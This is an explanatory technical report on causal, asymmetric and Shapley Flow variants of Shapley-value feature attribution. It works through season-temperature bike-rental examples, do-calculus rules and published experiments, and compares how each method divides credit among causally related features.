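# Causal Shapley values, asymmetric Shapley values and Shapley Flow: explaining a model's predictions with a causal graph

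## Shapley values, causal graphs and the example used throughout

Shapley values are a way to explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model. The model takes input variables, called features, such as age, income or temperature, and returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower defaults or the number of bicycles a city will rent out tomorrow. Shapley values split that number among the features, and each feature's share is called its attribution, or credit. The usual forms don't account for which features cause which. If a model uses both season and temperature, the calculation is the same whether season affects temperature or temperature affects season. Asymmetric Shapley values, causal Shapley values and Shapley Flow, which appeared between 2019 and 2021, each change one part of the usual calculation to include this causal knowledge.

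### Credit as an average over orders

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how players who earn something together might divide it. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

When Shapley values are used to explain a prediction, the features are the players. A coalition $S$ is a set of features whose values are treated as known, while the calculation averages over the values of the rest. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. With no features known, $v(\emptyset)$ is the average prediction over the data, and with the full set $N$ known, $v(N)$ is the prediction $f(x)$. The attributions have to account for the difference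 between these two values.

Now reveal the features one at a time. After each one the expected output moves, and the feature just revealed gets credit for the movement. The trouble is that the movement depends on the order. If two features carry nearly the same information, whichever comes first takes nearly all the credit and the second adds almost nothing. Shapley's answer is to go through every possible order and take the average. For $n$ features,

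$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[\,v(B_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(B_i^{\pi})\,\big]$$

where $\phi_i$ is the credit of feature $i$, the sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\pi$, and $B_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many papers print an equivalent formula that sums over coalitions instead:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\,v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\,\big]$$

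The fraction is the share of orderings in which the members of $S$ come first, in any arrangement, followed by $i$ and then everything else.

The main argument for this formula is a uniqueness theorem, which shows that no other way of dividing the credit satisfies four axioms. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) states these axioms for model explanation. Efficiency means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Linearity means that if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. The null-player axiom gives zero credit to a feature that never changes $v$ by joining a coalition. Symmetry gives equal credit to two features that change $v$ by the same amount whenever either joins a coalition containing neither.

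Efficiency is the easiest of the four to satisfy. In any single order, the steps from $v(\emptyset)$ to $v(N)$ add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so any weighted average of orders satisfies it too. Symmetry, however, depends on all orders having equal weight.

All four axioms are conditions on $v$, not on the model $f$. A trained model supplies only $f$, which needs a value for every feature and has no output for "season known, temperature unknown". Someone therefore has to decide how $v$ treats unknown features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in the Shapley family. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several methods named after Shapley, show that they give very different results on the same prediction, and conclude that these differences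 make the uniqueness theorem meaningless as a reason to trust any one of them.

### Two ways to leave a feature unknown

Marginal Shapley values draw the unknown features without regard to the known ones. Write $x_S$ for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the features outside the coalition, drawn at random from the data. Then

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

In practice, an analyst keeps the known values of the person whose prediction is being explained, fills in the other values from a randomly chosen row of the data, runs the model, and averages the outputs over many rows.

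Conditional Shapley values, which some papers call "on-manifold", draw the unknown features from their distribution given the known values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here only rows that match the person on the known features count. If the features are independent, matching makes no difference and the two value functions are the same. Otherwise they generally give different attributions.

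Some papers and software packages confusingly call marginal values "interventional". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) traces the name to a reading in which the analyst intervenes on the model's inputs, not on the things in the world that they represent, and prefers "marginal" for that reason. The best-known paper in the field added to the confusion. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee defined the value function in 2017 as a conditional expectation, but the estimation procedure they suggested computes a marginal expectation, as Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *shapr*.

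Each choice has a well-known fault. Marginal values require the model's output for inputs that cannot exist. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Two of its features are marital status and relationship. Suppose the coalition contains "marital status = never married", and the random row supplies "relationship = husband". The network must then make a prediction for a husband who has never married. Nothing in its training data constrained that prediction, but it still goes into the average with the sensible ones. When features are strongly dependent, much of the explanation can rest on such cases.

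Conditional values avoid the impossible husband, but they can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with two features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equal each other. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it doesn't use the second feature. The average prediction is $v(\emptyset) = 1/2$, and for the input $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the output is 1 once the first feature is known. Knowing only the second feature reveals the first, so the conditional $v(\{2\})$ is also 1. The second feature therefore raises the expectation by 1/2 when it is added first and by 0 when it is added last. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 1/4, which is half of the total credit. Under the marginal value function, $v(\{2\})$ stays at 1/2 and the second feature gets no credit.

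This is consistent with the null-player axiom, which Shapley values satisfy by theorem, because the axiom is about $v$ rather than $f$. Janzing and colleagues note that the conditional $v$ depends on the second feature even though $f$ does not. The axiom therefore doesn't guarantee zero attribution for a feature that $f$ ignores, which is the guarantee most users care about.

The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients, using a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The model kept three of the ten features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that in a fairness audit, a feature that the designers deliberately kept out of the model could still receive a sizeable attribution,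 and an auditor might conclude that the model relies on it.

They also found that continuous features cause a practical difficulty, because a patient may not share an exact value with any other patient. Conditioning on any single feature then leaves only the patient's own row, so whichever feature comes first in an order gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders gives every feature identical credit, whatever the model does. The usual solution is to count near matches or fit a distribution to the data, but the credit then depends on how near a match must be or which distribution is used.

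Giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use may not be a mistake, since that feature may carry information about the ones the model does use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right value function depends on the application.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

Both value functions use at most the joint distribution of the features, and that distribution alone does not show why two features vary together. A causal graph adds this information, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. The arrows do not form cycles unless the graph explicitly allows them.

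As Pearl defines it in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), a structural causal model gives each variable in the causal graph a function that determines its value from its direct causes and from background influences outside the model. "Temperature equals half the season index plus noise" is one such function. The model also gives the background influences a probability distribution.

The rest of this report refers to three positions in a graph, and one small graph contains all three. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) takes this graph from Pearl's work. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, and both the rain and the sprinkler affect whether the pavement is wet.

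Season is a confounder of rain and sprinkler, a common cause that makes them correlated though neither affects the other. Rain is a mediator between season and wet pavement because it passes on part of the season's effect. Wet pavement is a collider, a variable at which two arrows meet. If rain and sprinkler are unrelated within a season, knowing that the pavement is wet makes them related, because the sprinkler must have been on if it has not rained. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) states that adjusting for a confounder helps to remove bias, whereas adjusting for a collider can introduce it. Conditional Shapley values condition on every coalition, including those that contain a collider, so they pick up these induced correlations as well as the other correlations.

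Because of mediators, a feature can have both a direct and an indirect effect on the prediction. The direct effect is the change that comes from the feature's own value as an input to the model. The indirect effect is the change that comes through the other features it affects.

Pearl introduced the do-operator to distinguish causation from association. The expression $do(X = x)$ means setting $X$ to the value $x$ from outside. It replaces the function that normally determines $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this as erasing all arrows into $X$ on the graph. Arrows out of $X$ stay, so the variables it affects still respond to its new value.

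Setting a variable can give a very different answer from seeing it. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) uses an extreme case. A hidden variable $U$ is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and both $X$ and $Y$ simply copy it, with no arrow between them. (Think of air pressure driving both a barometer and the weather.) Someone who sees $X = 1$ can infer that $U = 1$, and so that $Y = 1$ for certain. Someone who sets $X = 1$ has cut the arrow from $U$ to $X$ and learned nothing about $U$, so $Y$ is 1 with probability one half, exactly as before:

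$$P(Y=1\mid X=1) = 1, \qquad P(Y=1\mid do(X=1)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Forcing the needle of a barometer does not bring rain.

Estimating the second probability normally requires an experiment, but not when the causal effect is identifiable. Pearl calls an effect identifiable if any two models that share the assumed graph and produce the same observational data must also give the same effect, so the graph and the data are enough to compute it. His do-calculus consists of three algebraic rules for rewriting an expression that contains $do$ into one that doesn't. Later work proved the rules complete, meaning that if no sequence of them removes the $do$, the effect is not identifiable from that graph.

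### Season, temperature and bike rentals

A two-feature example from Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, is small enough to work by hand and still tells the methods apart. Season $X_1$ affects temperature $X_2$, and a model predicts how many bikes a city will rent out. Season here is a number, higher in the warmer part of the year. All quantities are departures from their averages, so every mean is 0, and a prediction of 30 means 30 bikes more than usual. Heskes and colleagues leave the two slopes as symbols. With concrete numbers for them, the expected temperature given the season is

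$$\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid x_1] = 0.5\,x_1$$

and the model is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 10\,x_2$$

The model receives the season as an input but does not use it. Season can therefore affect the prediction only indirectly, through temperature, and temperature affects it only directly.

The prediction to explain is for a day with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$. Days at that point in the year are usually 1 degree above the annual average, but this one is 3 degrees above. The model predicts 30 and its average prediction is 0, so there are 30 bikes to divide between season and temperature.

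Two features give four coalitions. When neither feature is known, $v$ is 0. When temperature is known, $v$ is $10 \times 3 = 30$, whether or not the season is also known. The two value functions differ only for the coalition that contains season alone. The marginal value function draws temperature from the whole year, over which the mean temperature is 0, so it gives 0. The conditional value function draws temperature from days in that season, over which the mean temperature is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, so it gives $10 \times 1 = 10$.

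| Known features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Season | 0 | 10 |
| Temperature | 30 | 30 |
| Season and temperature | 30 | 30 |

With two features, there are only two orders to average. For the marginal Shapley values, if season comes first, it leaves the expectation at 0, and temperature then raises it to 30. If temperature comes first, it raises the expectation from 0 to 30, and season adds nothing. Season's average credit is therefore 0 and temperature's is 30.

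With the conditional value function and season first, season moves the expectation from 0 to 10 and temperature moves it from 10 to 30, a contribution of 20. With temperature first, temperature contributes 30 and season 0. The averages are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(10 + 0) = 5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(20 + 30) = 25$$

Both pairs add up to 30, as efficiency requires. The 5 for season is the fault that Janzing and colleagues described, since it gives credit to a feature absent from the model's formula. It is also arguably more informative than the marginal value of 0. Suppose a second day has the same temperature, $x_2 = 3$, but falls in the cold part of the year, $x_1 = -2$. The marginal values are again 0 and 30, so the explanation is the same for a mild day in a warm season and an unusually warm day in a cold season. The conditional values become −5 for season and 35 for temperature,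 because the cold season lowers the expected prediction and the temperature's contribution offsets that drop.

Still, neither calculation used the arrow from season to temperature. The conditional values are 5 and 25 because the two features are correlated, and Heskes and colleagues show that these values would be the same if temperature caused season or if both had a hidden common cause.

Causal Shapley values, from Heskes and colleagues, change the value function. They set the known features with the do-operator, while conditional Shapley values treat them as observed. Asymmetric Shapley values, from Frye and colleagues, average over only some of the feature orders, usually those in which causes come before their effects. Shapley Flow, from Wang and colleagues, assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph instead of the features.

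## Causal Shapley values: setting features instead of observing them

Causal Shapley values keep the average over all orders of the features but set the known ones with the do-operator. The value function of Heskes and colleagues is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

To compute it, an analyst fixes the features in $S$ at their values in the case to be explained. Other features that these affect, directly or indirectly, change in response, and the rest keep their original distribution. The analyst draws many samples this way, runs the model on each, and averages the outputs.

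*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) uses a salary example with age, education and seniority as features, where education affects seniority. Suppose we know only that an employee has a doctorate. The marginal value function combines the doctorate with the age and seniority of a random employee. The conditional value function takes both from employees with doctorates, who may be older than average. With the do-operator, seniority changes as a doctorate would change it, but age keeps its distribution across the whole workforce because education doesn't affect age.

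### Why the four axioms still hold

Shapley's theorem applies to any function that gives a number to every coalition, so it still holds when one value function replaces another. Sijben (2020), in *Causal Shapley values for interpretable machine learning*, a master's thesis that Heskes supervised, also explains that the axioms come from the structure of Shapley's formula, which the choice of $v$ doesn't change.

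Efficiency holds because $v(\emptyset)$ is still the average prediction and $v(N)$ is still the prediction. Linearity holds because the expected output of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their expected outputs. The null-player axiom and symmetry still follow from the formula, but they now imply different things about the features.

A feature is now a null player if setting it never changes the expected prediction, either directly or through other features. In the earlier example from Janzing and colleagues, two features are always equal and the model uses only the first. The second feature's credit now depends on why the two are equal. If the second copies the first, or both copy a hidden third variable, setting the second doesn't change the model's output, so it gets zero credit. If the first copies the second, setting the second changes the output, so it gets half the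 credit, as it did with conditional values.

Symmetry also needs care, because causal Shapley values can differ between two features that the model's formula weights equally. Sijben gives an example with two features that are each 0 or 1, where $X_2$ copies $X_1$ and the model is $f(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$. For the input $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, marginal and conditional Shapley values both give each feature 1/4, while causal values give 3/8 to the first and 1/8 to the second. Setting $X_1$ to 1 also makes $X_2$ equal to 1 and raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. Setting $X_2$ to 1 leaves $X_1$ at 0 half the time, so the expected output rises only to 3/4.

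That last figure includes the model's output for $x_1 = 0, x_2 = 1$, a combination that never occurs in the data. Setting an effect without also setting its cause can produce impossible inputs, so causal values still have this problem, though less than marginal values do.

### Splitting a contribution into direct and indirect effects

The do-operator also allows a finer accounting. Take one order of the features. Let $S$ be the set that comes before feature $i$ and $R$ the set that comes after it, and consider three expectations:

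$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_i, X_R)\mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

$$B = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, x_i, X_R)\mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, x_i, X_R)\mid do(X_S = x_S,\, X_i = x_i)\big]$$

$A$ is the expected output before anyone sets feature $i$, and $C$ is the expected output afterwards. $B$ lies between them: the model receives the value $x_i$, but the later features go on varying as if nobody had touched feature $i$. The contribution of $i$ in this order is $C - A$, and Heskes and colleagues split it in two:

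$$C - A = \underbrace{(B - A)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{(C - B)}_{\text{indirect}}$$

The direct effect comes from the new value of $i$ in the model's input, and the indirect effect comes from the other features changing in response. Averaging each effect over all orderings of the features gives every feature a direct and an indirect Shapley value.

In the bike example, season is 2, temperature is 3 and the model is $f = 10x_2$. When season comes first, $A$ is 0. $B$ is also 0, because the model doesn't use season and temperature still varies over the whole year. $C$ is 10, because temperature has shifted to its seasonal mean of 1. All of season's 10 is therefore indirect. Temperature's contributions, 20 in this order and 30 in the other, are direct, because season doesn't respond to temperature. Averaged over the two orders, season again gets 5, all indirect, and temperature gets 25,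 all direct.

Marginal values can contain only direct effects. Under the marginal value function, the known features don't affect the distribution of the unknown ones, so $B$ and $C$ are equal in every order and for every model. A genetic marker that affects a prediction only through other features, an example from Heskes and colleagues, therefore gets no credit, however strong its influence.

The total $C - A$ doesn't involve $B$, but the split does, and $B$ can include unrealistic inputs. If marital status affects relationship in the census model from the previous section, $B$ sets marital status to never married while relationship still varies freely, so the inputs again include never-married husbands. The size of each part can therefore depend on how the model treats such cases.

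### Four causal stories for the same data

So far, season has affected temperature. Heskes and colleagues keep the model and the joint distribution of the two features fixed, and change only the causal explanation for the correlation. When the arrow is reversed, $X_2$ affects $X_1$; their example is a model of hotel occupancy in which $X_2$ is season and $X_1$ is temperature. Their example of a hidden common cause is a genetic predisposition to both obesity ($X_1$) and sleep apnea ($X_2$), a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, in a model that predicts hours of sleep. In the fourth case, obesity and sleep apnea make each other worse.

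With the same numbers as before, only $v(\{1\})$ can differ between the stories, because the model uses only $X_2$. $v(\{1\})$ is 10 times the mean of $X_2$ after we set $X_1$ to 2, and the credit of $X_1$ is half of $v(\{1\})$.

Two rules of the do-calculus determine the mean of $X_2$ when $X_1$ is set, and with two variables each rule is a simple test on the graph. Rule 2 applies if erasing the arrows out of $X_1$ disconnects the two variables. Setting $X_1$ then has the same effect on the mean of $X_2$ as observing it. Rule 3 applies if erasing the arrows into $X_1$ disconnects them, in which case setting $X_1$ has no effect on $X_2$.

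When $X_1$ causes $X_2$, erasing the arrow out of $X_1$ leaves no connection between them, so rule 2 applies and the mean of $X_2$ is 1, its observed mean given $X_1 = 2$. When $X_2$ causes $X_1$, rule 3 erases the arrow into $X_1$, and the mean of $X_2$ stays at 0. The mean also stays at 0 when the two features share a hidden common cause, because rule 3 erases the arrow from that cause to $X_1$.

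| Causal story | Rule | Mean of $X_2$ after setting $X_1 = 2$ | Causal credit ($X_1$, $X_2$) | Conditional credit ($X_1$, $X_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | 2 | 1 | 5, 25 | 5, 25 |
| $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | 3 | 0 | 0, 30 | 5, 25 |
| Hidden common cause | 3 | 0 | 0, 30 | 5, 25 |
| Mutual influence | 2 | 1 | 5, 25 | 5, 25 |

Mutual influence is more complicated than the table suggests. When arrows run in both directions, each test erases only one of them, so both tests fail. Heskes and colleagues still apply rule 2, because they read the correlation as the equilibrium of a process in which each variable keeps adjusting to the other. On that reading, holding $X_1$ at 2 lets $X_2$ settle where it usually settles when $X_1$ is 2. If each variable instead followed a fixed equation containing the other, as in an ordinary structural causal model, a high $X_1$ would be partly an effect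 of a high $X_2$. Observing a high $X_1$ would then raise the expected value of $X_2$ more than setting it would, and the credit of $X_1$ would fall below 5.

Conditional values are the same in all four rows, and marginal values would also be the same in every row, at 0 and 30. Causal values agree with one or the other here, but in larger graphs they can differ from both. Sijben gives an example with three features that are each 0 or 1. A hidden variable makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ equal, $X_3$ copies $X_1$, and the model returns $X_3$. When all three features are 1, their Shapley values sum to 1/2. The marginal value is 1/2 for $X_3$ and 0 for the other two, while the conditional value is 1/6 for each feature. The causal value is 1/4 for both $X_1$ and $X_3$, and 0 for $X_2$, which has no effect on anything and matches $X_1$ only because of the hidden variable.

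### The bike-rental experiment

Heskes and colleagues tried the method on daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. Their model had seven features: the number of days since the start of 2011 (the trend), a sine and a cosine that encode the time of year, temperature, feeling temperature, wind speed and humidity. They trained XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, on a random 80 percent of the days and computed explanations for the rest.

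They did not want to assume a full causal graph of the weather, so they assumed only a partial order, with the trend first, the two season variables second and the four weather variables last. They attributed any further correlation between the season variables to a common cause, and any further correlation among the weather variables to mutual influence. To sample from the resulting distributions, they modelled the features as jointly Gaussian.

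Across the test days, marginal values attributed the predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal values attributed high summer rentals and low winter rentals much more to the season.

Two days in 2012 illustrate the contrast. On October 10, the temperature was 13 degrees Celsius and the model predicted 6117 rentals. On December 3, it was 13.27 degrees and the model predicted 6241. (A figure in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, a 2025 talk by Bucur, one of the method's inventors, gives the autumn date as October 9.) Thirteen degrees is cool for early October and mild for December, but marginal values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, with most of the credit going to temperature. Asymmetric values, which add causes before their effects, gave most of the credit to the cosine that encodes the season. Causal values credited both season and temperature, in different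 proportions on the two days. Heskes and colleagues call this the more natural explanation.

Their comparison of the two days left out ordinary conditional values. *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, Olsen's guide to the software package shapr, repeats the experiment with conditional values included. The marginal, asymmetric and causal values match the original ones, but the conditional values are "extremely similar" to the causal values. Olsen concludes that conditional values strike the same sensible balance.

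The worked example suggests why. When season causes temperature and the model uses only temperature, the two methods give the same values, 5 and 25. They differ when an effect is known but its cause is not, because a cold day is evidence of winter, whereas making a day cold would not cause winter. That difference changes the prediction only if the model uses season for something beyond temperature, and the small marginal credit for season suggests that the model in the experiment does so only slightly. The experiment is good evidence that causal values differ from marginal and asymmetric ones, but it gives little reason to prefer them to conditional values, which need no causal graph.

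In a second experiment, Heskes and colleagues trained a small neural network to separate people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment from healthy people. The data came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running study of patients and healthy volunteers. The features included age, education, a genetic risk factor and several biological markers. These features depend on each other only weakly, and the marginal and causal values were quite similar, even more so than in the first experiment.

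### The argument from how people explain things

Heskes and colleagues justify calling one division of the credit more natural than another by appealing to norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller set out in 1986. According to this theory, people who explain an event compare it with a more normal alternative, and what counts as normal depends on the context. Computing Shapley values involves the same kind of comparison, with the distribution of the unknown features defining what is normal.

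On this reading, marginal values use a crude idea of normality. They compare a 13-degree day in winter with the whole year, although most people would compare it with other winter days and find it warm. This is a fair objection to marginal values, but it doesn't favour causal values over conditional ones, which also compare a day with others in its season. Heskes and colleagues therefore need to argue separately that conditional values credit an influence that doesn't exist when a hidden common cause links two features, because changing one feature would not change the other.

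Research on how people judge causes also doesn't settle which orders to average. Heskes and colleagues link the use of all orders to an idea they trace to the philosopher David Lewis, that people judge causes by considering different possible scenarios. They also cite work by the psychologist Barbara Spellman and others suggesting that people give most of the credit or blame to the first cause in a chain of events over time. That would favour combining the do-operator with a causes-first order, which gives 10 to season and 20 to temperature in the worked example. Heskes and colleagues accept that the causes-first version may be preferable where there is a clear order in time. Otherwise they lean towards all orders, partly because the causes-first version's results can change abruptly when someone adds an arrow of zero strength.

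Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, use the same psychology to develop a different method. They formalize Kahneman and Miller's idea by requiring that if a feature has the same effect in two causal models but is a more abnormal cause in one, it gets more credit in that one. They also require that a feature get no credit if it could not have affected the outcome in the given case, and that a feature get some credit whenever any method that obeys this rule would give it some. They prove that their counterfactual Shapley values meet all three conditions and report that no earlier method does.

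One of Lee and colleagues' tests used images of coloured digits in which hue was strongly correlated with the digit. The zeros were white, so changing their hue had no effect. One classifier took the coloured images as input and another took grey versions. Conditional values gave the same explanation for both classifiers. Values based on the do-operator differed between the two. They correctly gave hue no credit in the grey classifier, but in the colour classifier they credited hue even for the white zeros. Lee and colleagues attribute this to averaging over all cases when the explanation concerns a single one. For the zeros, their method gave a range of possible credits that always included 0.

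They present these results as more intuitive explanations, but the intuitions are those of two invented engineers, Alice and Bob. Heskes and colleagues didn't run a user study either, and in their discussion they call for such studies to find out whether causal values meet practitioners' needs.

Six years later, no such study of causal Shapley values seems to have appeared. *Outcome-Explorer* (2021) describes a related study in which non-expert users worked with either an interactive causal graph or SHAP, the standard software for Shapley explanations. That design tests whether seeing the graph helps people, but not whether using it to divide the credit does.

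The closest large study is *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews using eight versions of Shapley values or no explanation. The study left out causal values on the grounds that the generative models or assumptions they require often don't suit systems that must respond within milliseconds. None of the eight versions reliably made participants more accurate, but several made them more confident. Compared with no explanation, conditional values multiplied the odds of reporting higher confidence by 1.58 and left the odds of a correct decision almost unchanged, at 0.99 times.

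This is a problem for an argument based on what feels natural. Conditional values were almost the same as causal ones on the bike data, so causal values might well have a similar effect on confidence. People may easily accept an explanation that matches how they already think, whether or not it helps them judge the prediction. A useful test of causal values would therefore have to measure users' decisions, such as whether they can predict what the model would do if a feature changed, and not only which explanation they prefer.

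### Losing credit to one's own effects

Wang and colleagues object, on grounds that don't depend on psychology, that causal Shapley values divide credit between a feature and the features it affects. A feature can therefore lose importance simply because its effects are also among the features being explained.

The bike example shows how much credit season can lose. On a day with season 2 and temperature 1, the usual value for that season, the prediction is 10 bikes above average. If season were the model's only input and the prediction were the same, season would get all 10. With temperature as a second feature, season gets 5. Now suppose there is a third feature, feeling temperature, which equals temperature, and the model uses it in place of temperature. Setting any one of the three features is enough to bring the expected prediction to 10 above average, so whichever comes first in an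 order gets all 10, and each feature averages 10/3 across the orders. Season's credit falls from 10 to 5 to about 3.3, although changing the season would have the same effect on the prediction in all three cases.

The split into direct and indirect effects doesn't help, because all of season's credit is indirect and it is the indirect part that shrinks.

Defenders of causal values can answer that some division is unavoidable, because efficiency requires the credits to add up to 10, and season and temperature can each account for the full 10 when set alone. Averaging over orders combines the 10 that season adds when temperature is free to respond with the 0 it adds when temperature is already fixed. An analyst who wants only the first number can calculate it from the value function as $v(\{\text{season}\}) - v(\emptyset)$, without computing a Shapley value. Wang and colleagues avoid the division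 by giving credit to the graph's arrows. A feature's importance is then the sum of the credits on its outgoing arrows. Season and temperature would both score 10 on this day, but the features' scores would no longer add up to the prediction.

This answer justifies the arithmetic, but comparing credit between models is still a problem in practice. The Washington data contain temperature, feeling temperature, wind speed and humidity, all downstream of season in the assumed order. Another city's model might use temperature alone. Season could then get more credit in the second city than in the first even if it had the same effect on the predictions in both.

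## Asymmetric Shapley values: adding causes before their effects

Asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional value function but average over only some orders of the features, usually those in which causes come before their effects. In the bike example, season always comes before temperature, so it gets its full 10 no matter how many weather variables the model uses.

### A cause and its copy

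The symmetry axiom gives equal credit to two features whose contributions are always equal. Frye and colleagues work out what this condition means for the conditional value function. For every coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid x_S, x_i\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid x_S, x_j\big]$$

so the two features carry the same information about the model's output, whatever else is known. This can happen because neither feature has anything to do with the output, but then the null-player axiom already gives both of them zero. More commonly, each feature determines the other. If one is the cause and the other its exact copy, an analyst might want to give the cause all the credit and the copy none, and symmetry forbids that.

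In an example from Janzing and colleagues, two features are always equal and the model returns the first. Conditional Shapley values give each feature 1/4. Asymmetric Shapley values drop the symmetry axiom, so the split depends on which feature is the cause. If the first feature causes the second, it is added first and gets the whole 1/2. If the second causes the first, the second gets the whole 1/2, and the only feature the model uses gets nothing. This may satisfy someone who wants to trace a prediction back to its origins in the world, but it should not satisfy someone auditing which inputs the model relies on.

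The argument is about features that are exact copies of each other, which are rare in real data. An ordering rule changes the credit of every pair of features it ranks, redundant or not, and most of the method's problems come from pairs that are not redundant.

### Weighted averages over orders

Give each order $\pi$ a weight $w(\pi)$ that is zero or positive, with all the weights adding up to 1. The asymmetric Shapley value of feature $i$ is

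$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\big[\,v(B_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(B_i^{\pi})\,\big]$$

where $B_i^{\pi}$ is again the set of features that come before $i$. Equal weights of $1/n!$ give back the ordinary Shapley value.

Game theorists had studied such averages, called random-order values, for decades. The standard reference is Weber (1988), *Probabilistic values for games*, which examines how much each of Shapley's axioms contributes to his result. *Value theory without symmetry* calls a solution a quasi-value if it satisfies all of Shapley's axioms except possibly symmetry, and shows that the quasi-values are the random-order values.

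Frye and colleagues therefore say that their values are the only ones to satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom. The theorem also needs monotonicity, which says that a feature that never lowers $v$ by joining a coalition must not get negative credit. Without it, in a two-feature problem, weights of 2 on one order and −1 on the other would also satisfy the three axioms. Since nobody would choose such weights, the omission makes no practical difference. More importantly, the axioms now allow a family of answers, and the analyst has to pick one by choosing $w$.

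### Causes first or effects first

Frye and colleagues describe two ways to weight the orders in which features are added. The distal approach, which favours root causes, gives equal weight to every order in which each known cause comes before everything it affects, and zero weight to all other orders. A cause then gets credit for how much it changes the expected prediction before its effects are added, and each effect gets credit for any further change it makes. The proximate approach, which favours immediate causes, adds effects before their causes, so a cause gets credit only for what it changes after its effects have been added.

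Neither approach requires a complete causal graph. An analyst who knows only that genes affect the stage of a disease, and has no view on where age belongs, can impose that one constraint. Three of the six orders of genes, stage and age put genes before stage, and each of those gets a weight of 1/3. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. If the analyst has no causal knowledge, every order is kept and the result is the ordinary conditional Shapley value, while a complete ranking leaves only one order. A partial ranking can permit too many orders to list, and *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) gives exact and sampling algorithms for this problem.

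Asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional value function because Frye and colleagues hold that causal knowledge doesn't help until the explanation gets the correlations right. The bike example supports this view. Under the marginal value function, season contributes 0 and temperature 30 whichever is added first, so the order makes no difference. The same is true of any model that adds up a separate function of each feature.

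Conditioning on a feature usually differs from setting it, but adding causes before their effects removes much of the difference. By the time an effect is added, all of its causes among the features are already known, so the calculation never uses a cold day as evidence of winter. Heskes and colleagues prove that if no hidden common cause links the features, setting features with the do-operator in a causes-first order gives the same values as conditioning on them.

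### Season and temperature in order

In the bike example, the conditional value function gives 10 when only season is known and 30 whenever temperature is known. If season is added first, it gets 10 and temperature gets the other 20. This means that a typical day at that time of year has 10 more rentals than average, and this day was warm enough for its season to add another 20. On the day with the same temperature in the cold part of the year, season gets −10 and temperature gets 40.

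In the hotel model, the arrow runs the other way, from season ($X_2$) to temperature ($X_1$). $X_2$ is therefore added first and gets all 30, and $X_1$ gets 0. Adding effects before their causes would give the same split in the original bike model, with 0 for season and 30 for temperature. Season would get 0 there because it adds no information about the prediction once we know the temperature.

If neither feature causes the other, the analyst leaves them unranked, both orders count, and the values are 5 and 25.

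| Causal story | Orders used | Asymmetric credit, causes first ($X_1$, $X_2$) | Causal credit ($X_1$, $X_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | $X_1$ first | 10, 20 | 5, 25 |
| $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | $X_2$ first | 0, 30 | 0, 30 |
| Hidden common cause | Both | 5, 25 | 0, 30 |
| Mutual influence | Both | 5, 25 | 5, 25 |

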